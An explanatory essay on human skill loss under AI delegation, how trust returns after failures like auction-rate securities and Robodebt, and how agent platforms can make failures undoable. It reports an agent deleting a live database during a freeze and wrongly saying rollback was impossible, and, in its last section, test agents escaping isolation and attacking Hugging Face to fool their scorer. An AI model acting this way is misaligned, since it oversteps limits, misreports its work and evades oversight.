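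In 1989, a plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method, but the material didn't come out right. They discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. Modern purification removed it, and the original workers had never known that it mattered. Production resumed around 2008, after years of work and tens of millions of dollars.

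The loss of Fogbank was therefore reversible for a rich government that could wait, but a hospital or a payment system couldn't wait that long. Operators can store an old version of a model indefinitely, and unlike a retired expert, it won't lose its skills. If the current agents fail, the operator may be able to bring back last year's. People have to take over only if the older versions share the fault, can't work with today's systems, or have no computers to run on.

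### Three models of dependence

Lost skill can create hysteresis, because removing the agents doesn't bring back the people who could do the work before. Three papers from 2026 model this effect mathematically. All three derive it from assumptions, and nobody has yet observed it in a real workforce.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe human capability H, from 0 to 1, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D:

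dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate. In the simulations, human capability stayed above 0.8 when K, the AI's ability relative to an expert's, was below 0.8, but fell to 0.16 when K was 0.9. The drop was steepest at a K of about 0.85.

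People remain dependent in this model because they always have a reason to delegate to an AI that is better than they are. If the agents stop working, that reason disappears, D drops to 0, and the equation no longer has a trap. Capability regrows from the small constant ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01. Starting from nothing, it reaches one half after about 4.6/α. They fitted α to national school mathematics scores and got 0.013 a year, which puts recovery to one half at about 350 years. That rate seems a poor guide to most jobs, since people train as pilots and doctors in a few years. If α were 1 a year, the same recovery would take less than five years. The recovery time therefore depends on α, which nobody has measured for the jobs that agents are taking over.

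The forgetting rates have weak support too. Park and colleagues fitted each rate to a single result, one of them from the Polish colonoscopy study, and treated a 38% failure rate among pilots on a test as a 38% loss of capability. They acknowledge that the evidence supports the rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a trap that remains after the AI has gone. Let z be people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, and s the amount of exploring and diagnosing they still do themselves:

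dz/dt = ηs·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

The key assumption is that γ is greater than 1, which makes a nearly lost skill disproportionately slow to rebuild, for example because the mentors have gone too. In Battu's example, η is 4, ρ is 1 and γ is 2. Without AI, s is 0.85 and capacity holds steady at about 0.95. Full use of AI lowers s to 0.25, and capacity starts to fall. When people stop using the AI, s returns to 0.85, but capacity recovers only if it is still above about 0.046.

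Suppose a skill that nobody practises falls to 37% of its level in two years. If the AI stops working after 8 years of full use, human capacity is about 0.10, and it climbs back to 0.9 over the next 11 or 12 years. If the AI stops after 12 years, capacity is about 0.02, and it keeps falling even without the AI. The point of no return comes after roughly 10 years, when people have lost about 95% of their original capacity.

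If γ were 1 in this example, any remaining skill would regrow. A value above 1 is plausible for a team whose members depend on one another, but less so for a skill that a person can learn from a manual. Battu doesn't present the numbers as estimates, and the model also allows the opposite outcome, in which an AI that prompts people to explore more raises their capacity.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, apply the idea to financial markets. Investors choose between AI and their own judgement, and fund managers risk their jobs if they lose money while investing differently from everyone else. When this career pressure passes a critical level, most investors switch to AI together. Their own judgement then gets less accurate the longer they rely on AI, so the pressure has to fall well below the original level before they switch back.

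Meng and Chen also present a theorem that, within a certain class of market models, this kind of hysteresis can occur only if something accumulates over time and makes the alternative to AI worse. They give skill loss as one example and lost institutional knowledge as another. The theorem seems too strong. Their own model can have two stable outcomes at the same level of career pressure, and which one occurs could then depend on history without any loss of skill. Users of the poor standard in the previous section were stuck in this way, although they hadn't forgotten anything.

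Skill loss makes a coordinated return to human judgement harder. Users of a bad standard can all switch together and be better off at once, but investors who all went back to their own judgement would be worse at it than they used to be until they had practised. Meng and Chen's data on 10,957 investment managers show portfolios becoming more alike, which is relevant to herding but doesn't measure skill.

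### Keeping a fallback

Regular practice helps in all of these accounts, but a little may not be enough. In Park and colleagues' simulations with K at 0.9, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of the maximum. Doing 40% without AI raised it to 0.53. Few companies would accept that much manual work, so it makes sense to concentrate practice on the tasks that must continue during an outage.

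Drills should exercise people's thinking as well as their manual skills. US aviation regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low, but the simulator results suggest that pilots also need practice in navigating without the map. Office staff could similarly practise working out from raw records which orders are outstanding, without asking an agent. An easier daily habit, which Battu also recommends, is for people to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes a few minutes per case and keeps them practising the part of the job they would need first if the agents stopped.

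Rotating staff gives more people practice at manual work. Suppose 60 people supervise a company's agents and 12 have to be able to run the essential work by hand. If each person spends one month in five on manual work, 12 are always doing it, and nobody goes more than four months without practice. Assigning the same 12 people permanently would give them more practice, but the company would have no trained replacements when they left.

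Written procedures are cheap to produce and help newcomers learn, but they contain only what their writers knew was important. A perfect record of the Fogbank process as its workers understood it would still have left out the impurity. One way to find such gaps is to give the instructions to someone who has never done the job and see where they get stuck. People also need to be able to reach the instructions when the main systems are down.

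Ukraine's crews also needed breakers that a person could operate. A business can easily lose its equivalent. If agents deal with suppliers entirely through software connections, the company may drop the order forms, phone lines and screens that people used to work with. Staff who know what to order could then have no way to order it. Keeping a plain interface for people costs money every year, and it is an obvious target for budget cuts because nobody uses it.

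Even with skilled people and working equipment, a company may have too few people to do the agents' work. If agents process 20,000 insurance claims a day and the company has kept 50 people who can each handle 40, those people can process 2,000, a tenth of the total. After a week, 126,000 claims are waiting. The agents could clear the backlog if they started working again, but the 50 people never could. In Ukraine, the crews had to visit a few dozen substations, a much smaller job than making thousands of decisions an hour.

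A company in this position needs to decide in advance which claims can't wait, such as those from people whose homes are uninhabitable. For a longer outage, it would have to hire former staff, and many other companies might be trying to hire the same people. Battu argues that companies will keep too little of this human capacity because others get part of the benefit. Regulators could correct for that in hospitals, power grids and payment systems by requiring regular drills with the agents switched off and checking how much work people complete.

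## When does trust fail to return?

A system can work again and still have no users, because the people who left don't believe it works. The clearest case is an American financial market that stopped working in February 2008 and never restarted.

### A market that nobody went back to

Auction-rate securities were long-term loans, mostly to cities, student lenders and investment funds, that investors treated almost as cash. Every few weeks, holders could sell at an auction, where each bidder named the lowest interest rate they would accept. The lowest rate at which everything on sale could be sold then applied to the whole issue until the next auction. If there were too few bids, the auction failed, the sellers had to keep their securities, and the borrower paid a maximum rate set in the contract. By the end of 2007, the market was worth about $330 billion, according to Han and Li (2008),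 in *Liquidity, Runs, and Security Design*.

Before January 2008, no auction of a municipal bond had ever failed. The banks that ran the auctions bid with their own money whenever bids fell short, although no contract required this. During the credit crisis, the practice became expensive. UBS held between $1 billion and $2 billion of the securities in early 2007 and nearly $10 billion by 8 February 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Auction-Rate Securities*. The following week, the big banks stopped bidding at almost the same time. Han and Li argue that no bank wanted to damage its reputation by stopping first, but that the damage looked smaller once another bank had stopped. On 13 February, more than 80% of auctions failed.

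Bidders stayed away because even a small chance of failure outweighed the extra interest. Suppose a bidder puts $100,000 into the securities for 35 days to earn 0.2 percentage points a year more than a money-market fund pays. The extra interest is about $19. If the next auction fails, selling privately might mean a loss of 20%, or $20,000. (Companies that marked down their holdings typically did so by 15% to 30%.) Bidding is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about one in a thousand. Each bidder who stays away makes failure more likely for the rest, so if enough bidders fear a failure, they cause one.

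Economists disagree about how much of this was panic. Han and Li found that bond quality and other fundamentals could not explain a significant part of the failures. McConnell and Saretto (2010), in *Auction failures and the market for auction rate securities*, found that even at the worst point fewer than half of the securities had failed auctions, and that failure depended on the maximum interest rate the security could pay. Liu, McConnell and Saretto (2010), in *Why Did Auction Rate Bond Auctions Fail During 2007-2008?*, conclude that few if any auctions would have failed without such caps. The failure rates probably differ because the researchers counted different things. The explanations are compatible, since panic can explain why so many holders sold at once, while the caps explain which auctions couldn't attract new buyers.

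The caps also help explain why the market didn't restart. If a stuck bond pays 20% interest, investors are happy to hold it, so they bid. But the borrower then has a strong reason to redeem it, as the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey did after its rates rose as high as 20%. If the cap is low, the borrower is content but investors want to leave. Investors would have come back for a high enough rate, but borrowers had cheaper options.

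### Who got their money back

Small investors did best. State attorneys general and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, accused banks of selling the securities as equivalent to cash without disclosing the risk. Most of the big banks settled by agreeing to buy the securities back from individuals, charities and small businesses. The SEC reported that the settling firms returned more than $67 billion to customers. The settlements left out many large companies. Of 430 that held the securities, 395 had written down the value of their holdings.

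Borrowers had refinanced about $120 billion by July 2009. Cities could issue ordinary bonds backed by their taxes, but student lenders often had only the income from a fixed pool of loans. Nonprofit lenders had restructured just $3 billion of their $80 billion by August 2008. Four years after the collapse, about $100 billion was still outstanding, according to the Wall Street Journal's *For Many Auction-Rate Investors, the Freeze Goes On*.

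A few auctions still take place. The *2025 Fact Book* (2026) from the MSRB, which regulates municipal bond dealers, lists 43 rate resets for municipal auction-rate securities in December 2025, 32 of them set by auction. Variable-rate demand obligations, a similar product, had 21,946 resets that month. Their holders have a contractual right to sell them back at short notice, and a bank usually guarantees that they will be paid.

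The auction-rate securities market is gone, but investors can still lend to cities for short periods while the cities borrow for long ones. By the earlier definition, comparable function returned, at least for cities. The replacement costs more because it includes a bank guarantee, which added about 0.65 percentage points to borrowing costs by one 2004 estimate. Auction-rate securities were cheaper partly because they had no such guarantee, though two thirds of the corporate treasurers who held them thought the banks had implied one. Investors' distrust was reasonable once they knew the guarantee didn't exist.

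### Shares and aircraft

American stocks also lost about half their value between late 2007 and early 2009, but people went back to them. According to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, the percentage of families who owned stock, directly or through funds and pensions, fell from 53% in 2007 to 49% in 2013 and then rose to 58% in 2022. Stock exchanges kept working during the crash, so anyone could sell at some price. Someone who had sold everything could watch prices recover without risking any money, whereas nobody could learn whether auctions would work again unless other people bid. Many employers also enrol staff in pension plans automatically, so people can become shareholders without first deciding to trust the market.

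Regulators worldwide grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software that had pushed the noses of both planes down, and it has since made millions of flights. Passengers rarely choose a flight by aircraft model, and airlines had few alternatives because the rival manufacturer Airbus had orders for years ahead. Regulators could inspect the repair and decide for everyone, and the flights that followed provided evidence about the repair that doubtful passengers didn't have to gather themselves.

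Users seem more likely to return if they can see that a system works before relying on it. A public record of an agent's completed tasks would help, if someone other than its developer checked it.

### How long bad experiences last

Bad financial experiences can affect people for decades. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock returns, controlling for age, year and household characteristics. People who had experienced low returns were less likely to own shares, invested less if they did, and were more pessimistic about future returns. Recent returns mattered most, but returns early in life still had an effect several decades later.

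The effect is large. Gorman's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* summarises an earlier version of the study, in which households at the 90th percentile of lifetime returns were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than those with very poor returns. On average, 28.5% of households owned shares by that study's measure.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted share ownership among people raised in West Germany but not among those raised in the East. This suggests that people's interpretation of an event matters as well as the event itself, so people who live through the same agent failure may draw different lessons from it.

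Trust in other people also affects whether people buy stocks and how much they invest. *Trusting the Stock Market* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2008) compared Dutch households' finances with their answers to a question about whether most people can be trusted. Trusting others raised the probability of buying stocks by half of the sample average, and raised the share of wealth that investors put into them by 3.4 percentage points. These results held after accounting for people's dislike of risk and of unknown odds.

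Even slight distrust can keep someone from investing. Suppose a fund is expected to return 8% if it is honest, and a savings account pays 3%. A person who sees a 5% chance that the fund is a fraud and will take everything expects to end up with 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026 times their money, slightly less than the 1.03 from the savings account. A person who sees a 4% chance expects 1.037 and invests. But Guiso and colleagues measured general trust at only one time, so their study doesn't show how people regain trust after losing it.

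### The learning trap

People can also avoid a good system because they had bad luck with it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people who overrate a system keep using it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stop using it and so gather no evidence that could correct them.

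Suppose a user requires an agent to succeed at least 85% of the time. The agent's true success rate is 95%, and it has succeeded on nine of its first ten tasks. If it fails the next one, its record drops to 9 out of 11, about 82%, and the user leaves. If the user checks the record after every task and applies the rule strictly, there is about a 19% chance that they will eventually leave, even though the agent meets their requirement. They would nearly always do so within the next 20 or so tasks. If the agent's true rate were 75%, the same user would almost certainly leave in the end, which would be the right decision.

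This trap is usually easy to escape. Three successes in a row would bring the record to 12 out of 14, or 86%, and an agent that is 95% reliable has an 86% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The user could set three tasks whose answers they already know, or the developer could offer free trials. Denrell shows that the bias also arises when people use a disliked option less, because evidence then arrives too slowly. Someone who gives the agent only one task a week needs at least three weeks to change their mind.

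Trust is much harder to regain when a single failure does great harm. If a hospital requires 99.9% reliability, it needs about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent meets the standard. Few hospitals could collect that many on their own, so most would have to pool their records.

Auction-rate securities ended up in a similar position, but for a different reason. The agent in this example works well whether or not the user comes back, so a free trial solves the problem. An auction fails because people stay away, so a bidder who returns alone learns nothing useful and may lose a lot of money. A marketplace that is useful only if enough agents take part could fail in the same way, much like the message standards discussed earlier. Its operator would have to give participants a guarantee or persuade many of them to return together.

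### When distrust is the right response

Some systems deserve to lose people's trust for good. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It often took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income, would appear to have earned A$650 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then sent a bill, and the person had to prove it wrong. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people, and those who trusted the calculation paid money they didn't owe.

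In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded the whole allowance back. Their software scored applicants for risk and counted non-Dutch nationality against them. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parents who now avoid a benefit for fear of a ruinous bill may lose money they are entitled to, so their distrust could harm them even though it is justified. Telling them that the system is better now would probably not be enough. The government has instead planned to pay childcare providers directly, which would remove most of the risk to parents. Like the guarantee in the newer municipal securities, this would let people use the system without having to trust it as much.

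The British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 branch managers, many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the managers had no access to the data that would have shown Horizon was wrong. Horizon was still running in 2025, years after the High Court had found serious faults in it, because the Post Office had no replacement ready, so branch managers had to keep using it whether they trusted it or not.

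These cases suggest that whether distrust is harmful depends on what has changed since the failure. It is harmful when users stay away even though the fault has been fixed and independent people can confirm this. If the same people run the system by the same rules and nobody can check their claims, staying away is sensible. For public systems, it also matters who bears the consequences of a mistake. Robodebt would have done far less damage if the government had had to prove each debt before collecting it.

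### Trust in agents, and between them

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is too recent to show whether people will distrust agents for long. That will probably depend largely on how finely they distinguish between agents. Passengers and regulators treated the 737 MAX separately from other aircraft, and bond investors mainly avoided securities with low caps. But when curl stopped paying for bug reports because of poor AI submissions, people who sent careful reports lost the reward too. If users distrust all agents because of one developer's product, they will stop learning about the others as well.

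Agents that rate one another could fall into the learning trap much faster than people. Suppose 1,000 agents each keep a private record of a supplier, all starting from nine successes in ten, and stop buying if their record drops below 85%. If the supplier's true success rate is 95%, about 190 agents leave by mistake and 810 keep buying. If the agents instead share one record and check it after every purchase, the chance of a mistake is still about 19%, but a mistake makes all 1,000 leave at once, and none remain to discover the error. Sharing records works much better if the agents wait for a large batch of results, because the average over 1,000 purchases would almost always fall between 93% and 97%.

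A group could also have a few agents keep buying from suppliers that the rest avoid. In the model of paired agents described earlier, a collapsed pair could recover if one partner kept offering to cooperate. Small purchases would keep the cost low, but a dishonest supplier could behave well on small orders and then cheat on a large one. The group should therefore raise order limits slowly and require a deposit that the supplier loses if it cheats.

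An agent's record can also go out of date overnight, in a way a person's rarely does, because a developer can replace the model behind the agent. A long history of failure or success may then be poor evidence about the new version. A permanent ban would keep other agents from noticing a real repair, but if every update erased the record, a developer could escape a bad reputation by renaming its agent. A reasonable compromise is to attach the record to the developer and let a ban expire after a major update, with the new version starting again on small, reversible tasks.

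## Can agent platforms be built so that failures can be undone?

Starting an agent on small, reversible tasks works only if someone knows which tasks are reversible. An agent's actions fall into three broad kinds:

| Kind | Example | What it takes to undo | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be rolled back | Editing a file | A saved copy | Nothing, if nobody has used the edited file |
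| Can be compensated for | Paying the wrong supplier | A refund | Fees and delay |
| Can't be recalled | Publishing a secret | Nothing works | Copies in other people's hands |

An action that can be undone exactly in one situation may not be in another. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. So a company can fully undo a wrong price in a private draft, but not on its website after a customer has ordered at that price.

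Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools, meaning functions that an agent can call, such as "send email". They found that 333 change nothing, and labelled the other 203 as irreversible (115), hard to recover from (39), compensable (18) or restorable (31). The labels are a small company's drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, about half of the ratings changed, mostly to a category that is harder to undo. The labels also reflect the broadest use of each tool, so they don't show how often agents do irreversible things.

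### Restoring a saved state

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to. It should cover both what the agent knows and what it has changed, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats as separate layers. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and found that some restore the conversation and the agent's progress but not its files. An agent that returns to step 3 may then find the files from step 9 and make the same changes twice. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes rollbacks that undo file edits but leave running programs as they were.

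Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, changed another paragraph as a colleague might, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's change in all four test files. A tool that merges changes kept it each time, but when both changes were on the same line, the tool left the file alone for a person to sort out. In a test with version-control software, undoing the latest change removed a colleague's work but left the agent's mistake. A platform therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survived.

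The best-known agent accident so far ended with a successful recovery. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version, but the rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) instead reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

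Lemkin recovered data that he could easily have given up on. People need a way to see their restore options without asking the agent that caused the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones automatically, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode. According to its *Data recovery* page, Replit now offers customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a live database, which would cover an accident like Lemkin's.

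### Transactions and sagas

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. For example, a bank transfer must not take $100 from one account without adding it to the other, even if the system crashes partway through. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to agents, so that an agent's work takes effect only if it passes the checks for the task.

A database may make other users wait until a transaction finishes, so transactions suit short jobs better than an agent's work, which can take hours. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a sequence of short transactions that take effect separately. If a later step fails, the system runs compensating steps to make up for the earlier ones.

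An agent should put off steps it can't undo for as long as possible. Suppose it is booking a trip with a hotel it can cancel for free, a train that costs $10 to cancel and a non-refundable $150 concert ticket. If it books them in that order and the concert is sold out, it cancels the hotel and train and loses $10. If it buys the concert ticket first and then finds the hotel is full, it loses $150. With a 5% chance of each booking failing, the expected loss is about 45 cents with the concert last and about $14 with it first.

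### The domino effect

Restoring one agent can force others to go back too. Suppose a planner agent sends orders to a buyer, the buyer reports prices to a bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper tells the planner how much money is left. Each saves its state whenever it likes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | All three start and save |
| 9:30 | Planner messages buyer |
| 9:45 | Buyer messages bookkeeper |
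| 10:00 | Bookkeeper saves |
| 10:20 | Bookkeeper messages planner |
| 10:30 | Buyer saves |
| 10:40 | Buyer messages bookkeeper |
| 11:00 | Planner saves |
| 11:10 | Planner messages buyer |
| 11:20 | Someone finds that the planner has been wrong since 11:05 |

If a sender goes back to before it sent a message, the receiver has to go back to before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver would be acting on something that nobody sent. So the rollback spreads:

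1. The planner returns to 11:00, which cancels its 11:10 message.
2. The buyer has read that message, so it returns to 10:30. This cancels its 10:40 message.
3. The bookkeeper returns to 10:00, which cancels its 10:20 message.
4. The planner's 11:00 save already includes the 10:20 message, so the planner returns to 9:00. This cancels its 9:30 message.
5. The buyer's 10:30 save includes the 9:30 message, so the buyer returns to 9:00, which cancels its 9:45 message.
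6. The bookkeeper's 10:00 save includes the 9:45 message, so it returns to 9:00 as well.

The three agents lose seven hours of work between them to fix a mistake that was 15 minutes old. If all three had saved at 11:00, they would have lost one hour. This is the domino effect, which Brian Randell described in 1975. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, Randell and Xu (2025) explain that a single error can leave interacting programs unable to recover if they save without coordinating. Saving more often helps only if the extra saves happen to be consistent with one another.

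With AI agents, unlike Randell's programs, the planner can simply tell the buyer to ignore the 11:10 order. That will probably be enough for most small mistakes. It is less reliable if the buyer has made ten decisions since then and can't tell which of them depended on the order. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) and *SagaLLM* (2025) record which steps depend on which, so that a system can find the affected steps and leave the rest alone.

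### Saving at a consistent moment

Agents can avoid the domino effect by saving states that are consistent with each other. They can't all save at the same instant, because they don't share a clock and messages take time to arrive. Suppose one agent has $100 and sends $40 to another, which has nothing. If the snapshot records the sender before the payment and the receiver after it, the total is $140, and restoring it creates an extra $40. If it records the sender after the payment and the receiver before it, $40 disappears.

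*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how to save a consistent snapshot across agents using a special message called a marker. Any agent can start a snapshot by saving its own state, then sending a marker to every agent it sends messages to before sending anything else. An agent that receives its first marker saves its state immediately, before reading anything further from that sender, and sends out its own markers. Each agent also records any message that arrives after its own save but before the sender's marker, because that message was in transit when the snapshot was taken.

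If the sender in the example saves a balance of $100, its marker reaches the receiver before the $40 does, so the receiver saves a balance of $0. If the sender pays first, it saves a balance of $60, and the receiver either saves one of $40 or saves one of $0 and records the $40 as in transit. The total is $100 in every case.

The method requires messages to arrive in the order they were sent, and every agent has to follow the rules. An agent that ignores markers can leave a snapshot with missing or duplicated messages. One company can easily impose the rules on its own agents, but agents from many companies would need a shared protocol that includes them. The companies would also need to agree to return to the snapshot together, and one that had done well since then might refuse. Agents that influence one another through a shared document or a website bypass the markers.

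### Tools for undoing what agents do

Researchers have built several undo systems for agents since 2025, but the field is still small. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) is the most relevant to outages. Its agents detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud systems. They make repairs in small batches and measure how severe the fault is. If a batch makes things worse, an undo agent reverses its steps, starting with the latest. This addresses Hochstein's worry about agents that keep making an outage worse. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents, but test problems are easier than real outages in relevant ways. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that all reports of such agents in real use come from the companies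 that built them, and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

An undo system can also avoid relying on the model's judgement. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), each action has a declared undo step, such as "cancel" for "book". The system logs what the agent does and runs the undo steps in reverse order when a task fails and can't be recovered. This seems safer than asking a confused agent to undo its own actions, though it works only for actions that somebody has paired with an undo step.

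*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent that is stuck return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice. The system restores the agent's conversation and files from that point and adds a note about what went wrong. In tests on 82 long engineering tasks, seven models completed between 28.0% and 73.2% of the tasks without rewinding. For the two models used to compare methods, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that carried on, started again with notes, or had a safety reviewer check each action. But AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and can't undo a request to an outside service.

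Delaying an irreversible action is often easier than undoing it. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) runs an agent's changes on a separate copy and holds emails and other outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. Before an agent acts, *POLAR* (2026) works out how to reverse the action, and blocks it if reversing it would be too hard.

### Limiting what needs undoing

The number of irreversible mistakes depends on how fast agents act and how long people take to notice a problem. If faulty agents send 100 messages an hour and someone notices after three hours, 300 messages have gone out that nobody can recall. A limit of 20 an hour reduces this to 60. An outbox that holds each message for three hours before sending it reduces this to zero, but also delays every correct message. With better monitoring, a company that noticed problems within ten minutes could shorten the delay to ten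 minutes.

Engineers already use several methods to contain failures:

- A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service after too many failures, then lets one call through after a pause to see whether the service works again. This helps prevent retry storms. For agents, it could also respond to a jump in deletions or refunds by blocking that one tool.
- Load shedding means refusing less important requests so that the rest get through. A platform might drop agents' overnight research jobs before it drops hospital bookings.
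- Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced service. An agent that loses access to payments could still draft them for a person to send.

Graceful degradation matters most where stopping is dangerous. A company can pause its marketing emails at any time, but air traffic controllers have to keep guiding the planes already in the air.

Asking a person before each risky action is safer but slow. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how often different rules would have interrupted the agent. They also checked whether the rules would have paused 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action:

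| When the agent has to ask | Questions in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attacks paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Before anything hard to undo, and before web requests that might leak data | 1,904 | 29 |

The improvement from 18 to 29 comes entirely from treating web requests as possible leaks, and no real person answered the questions. The workload is clearer, since the strictest rule asks about 1.6 questions per run. A company with 10,000 runs a day would have to answer almost 16,000 questions. At 30 seconds each, that is full-time work for about 16 people, and people who approve a thousand requests a day will probably stop reading them. It seems better to let agents act freely on things the platform can restore, and to ask people only about the rest.

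A company also needs to test its undo steps. Waghmare and Sufi found that a documented way to undo a change in Git, a popular version-control tool, worked in ordinary cases but lost information if a merge was in progress. A test should therefore restore a copy of a system that people are using, with half-finished work in it.

### Will a restored agent make the same mistake again?

Returning to a checkpoint doesn't help if the checkpoint already contains the cause of the failure. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, showed that this problem is hard to avoid in ordinary software. To recover from a failure without the user noticing, a program has to save its work before showing any result that it might not reproduce, but it must not save once the failure has become inevitable. These requirements conflicted for more than 90%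 of the application faults they studied.

Retrying may work for an AI agent because a model's answers are partly random. If an agent makes a mistake 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of three failures in a row is 2.7%. But the attempts aren't independent if the saved conversation contains a false statement or a malicious instruction, so the platform has to delete that text or restore a version from before it arrived.

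Zhuang and colleagues' note about the failed attempt is a sensible way to stop an agent from repeating it. But because the failed agent writes the note, it could also carry the problem back into the restored conversation. Wu and colleagues' agents often carried out harmful plans they found in earlier agents' work, so something other than the failed agent should check the note.

### When undoing causes damage

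An undo tool can fail or be misused. Microsoft's automatic rollback failed in 2020 because the fault had corrupted its records. An attacker with access to a rollback tool could remove a security fix or erase the evidence of a break-in, so rolling back a security change should require a second person's approval.

*Always-On Agents* describes how even a rollback done in good faith can go wrong. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the platform then restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent sees an unpaid invoice and pays again. Because a model rarely writes the same request identically twice, the bank may not recognise the second payment as a duplicate. A restored agent might similarly regain a permission that its owner had withdrawn. The remedy is to record outside actions and current permissions in a log that no rollback can change, and to make the agent check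 it. Banks can also help by refusing a second payment with the same reference number, if the platform assigns the number when the task starts.

### Systems that belong to other people

No platform can roll back another company's records. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) gives the example of a cash machine, which can't take back money it has handed to a customer. The survey's solution is to make sure, before the machine pays out, that the system can recover its own record of the payment after any later failure. This keeps the system's records correct, even though the money is gone.

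Companies can undo more if they agree in advance to allow it. For example, a marketplace could let agents cancel any order within an hour and bar sellers from shipping until the hour is over. Suppose one purchase sets off a chain of ten orders, each company ordering from the next. If every company orders immediately, the whole chain is final in little more than an hour, but cancelling the first order in the 59th minute means cancelling all ten. If each company waits until its own customer can no longer cancel, a cancellation affects only one order, but the chain takes ten hours to become final. Marketplaces would probably prefer the faster version, which is safe only if agents can cancel as quickly and reliably as they order.

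Free cancellation also invites abuse, since an agent could reserve ten hotels and keep the cheapest. A small fee would discourage this, but it would also make honest mistakes slightly more expensive. Cancellation windows can't undo a data leak, so the best protection against leaks is to give agents access only to the data their task requires.

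## Do today's agent ecosystems meet any of these conditions?

The largest known failure involving many agents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best evidence so far of how much people can undo after such a failure, and how quickly.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off its usual safety filters to see what the models could do, and it intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared internal store of software packages.

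Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was on loan from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

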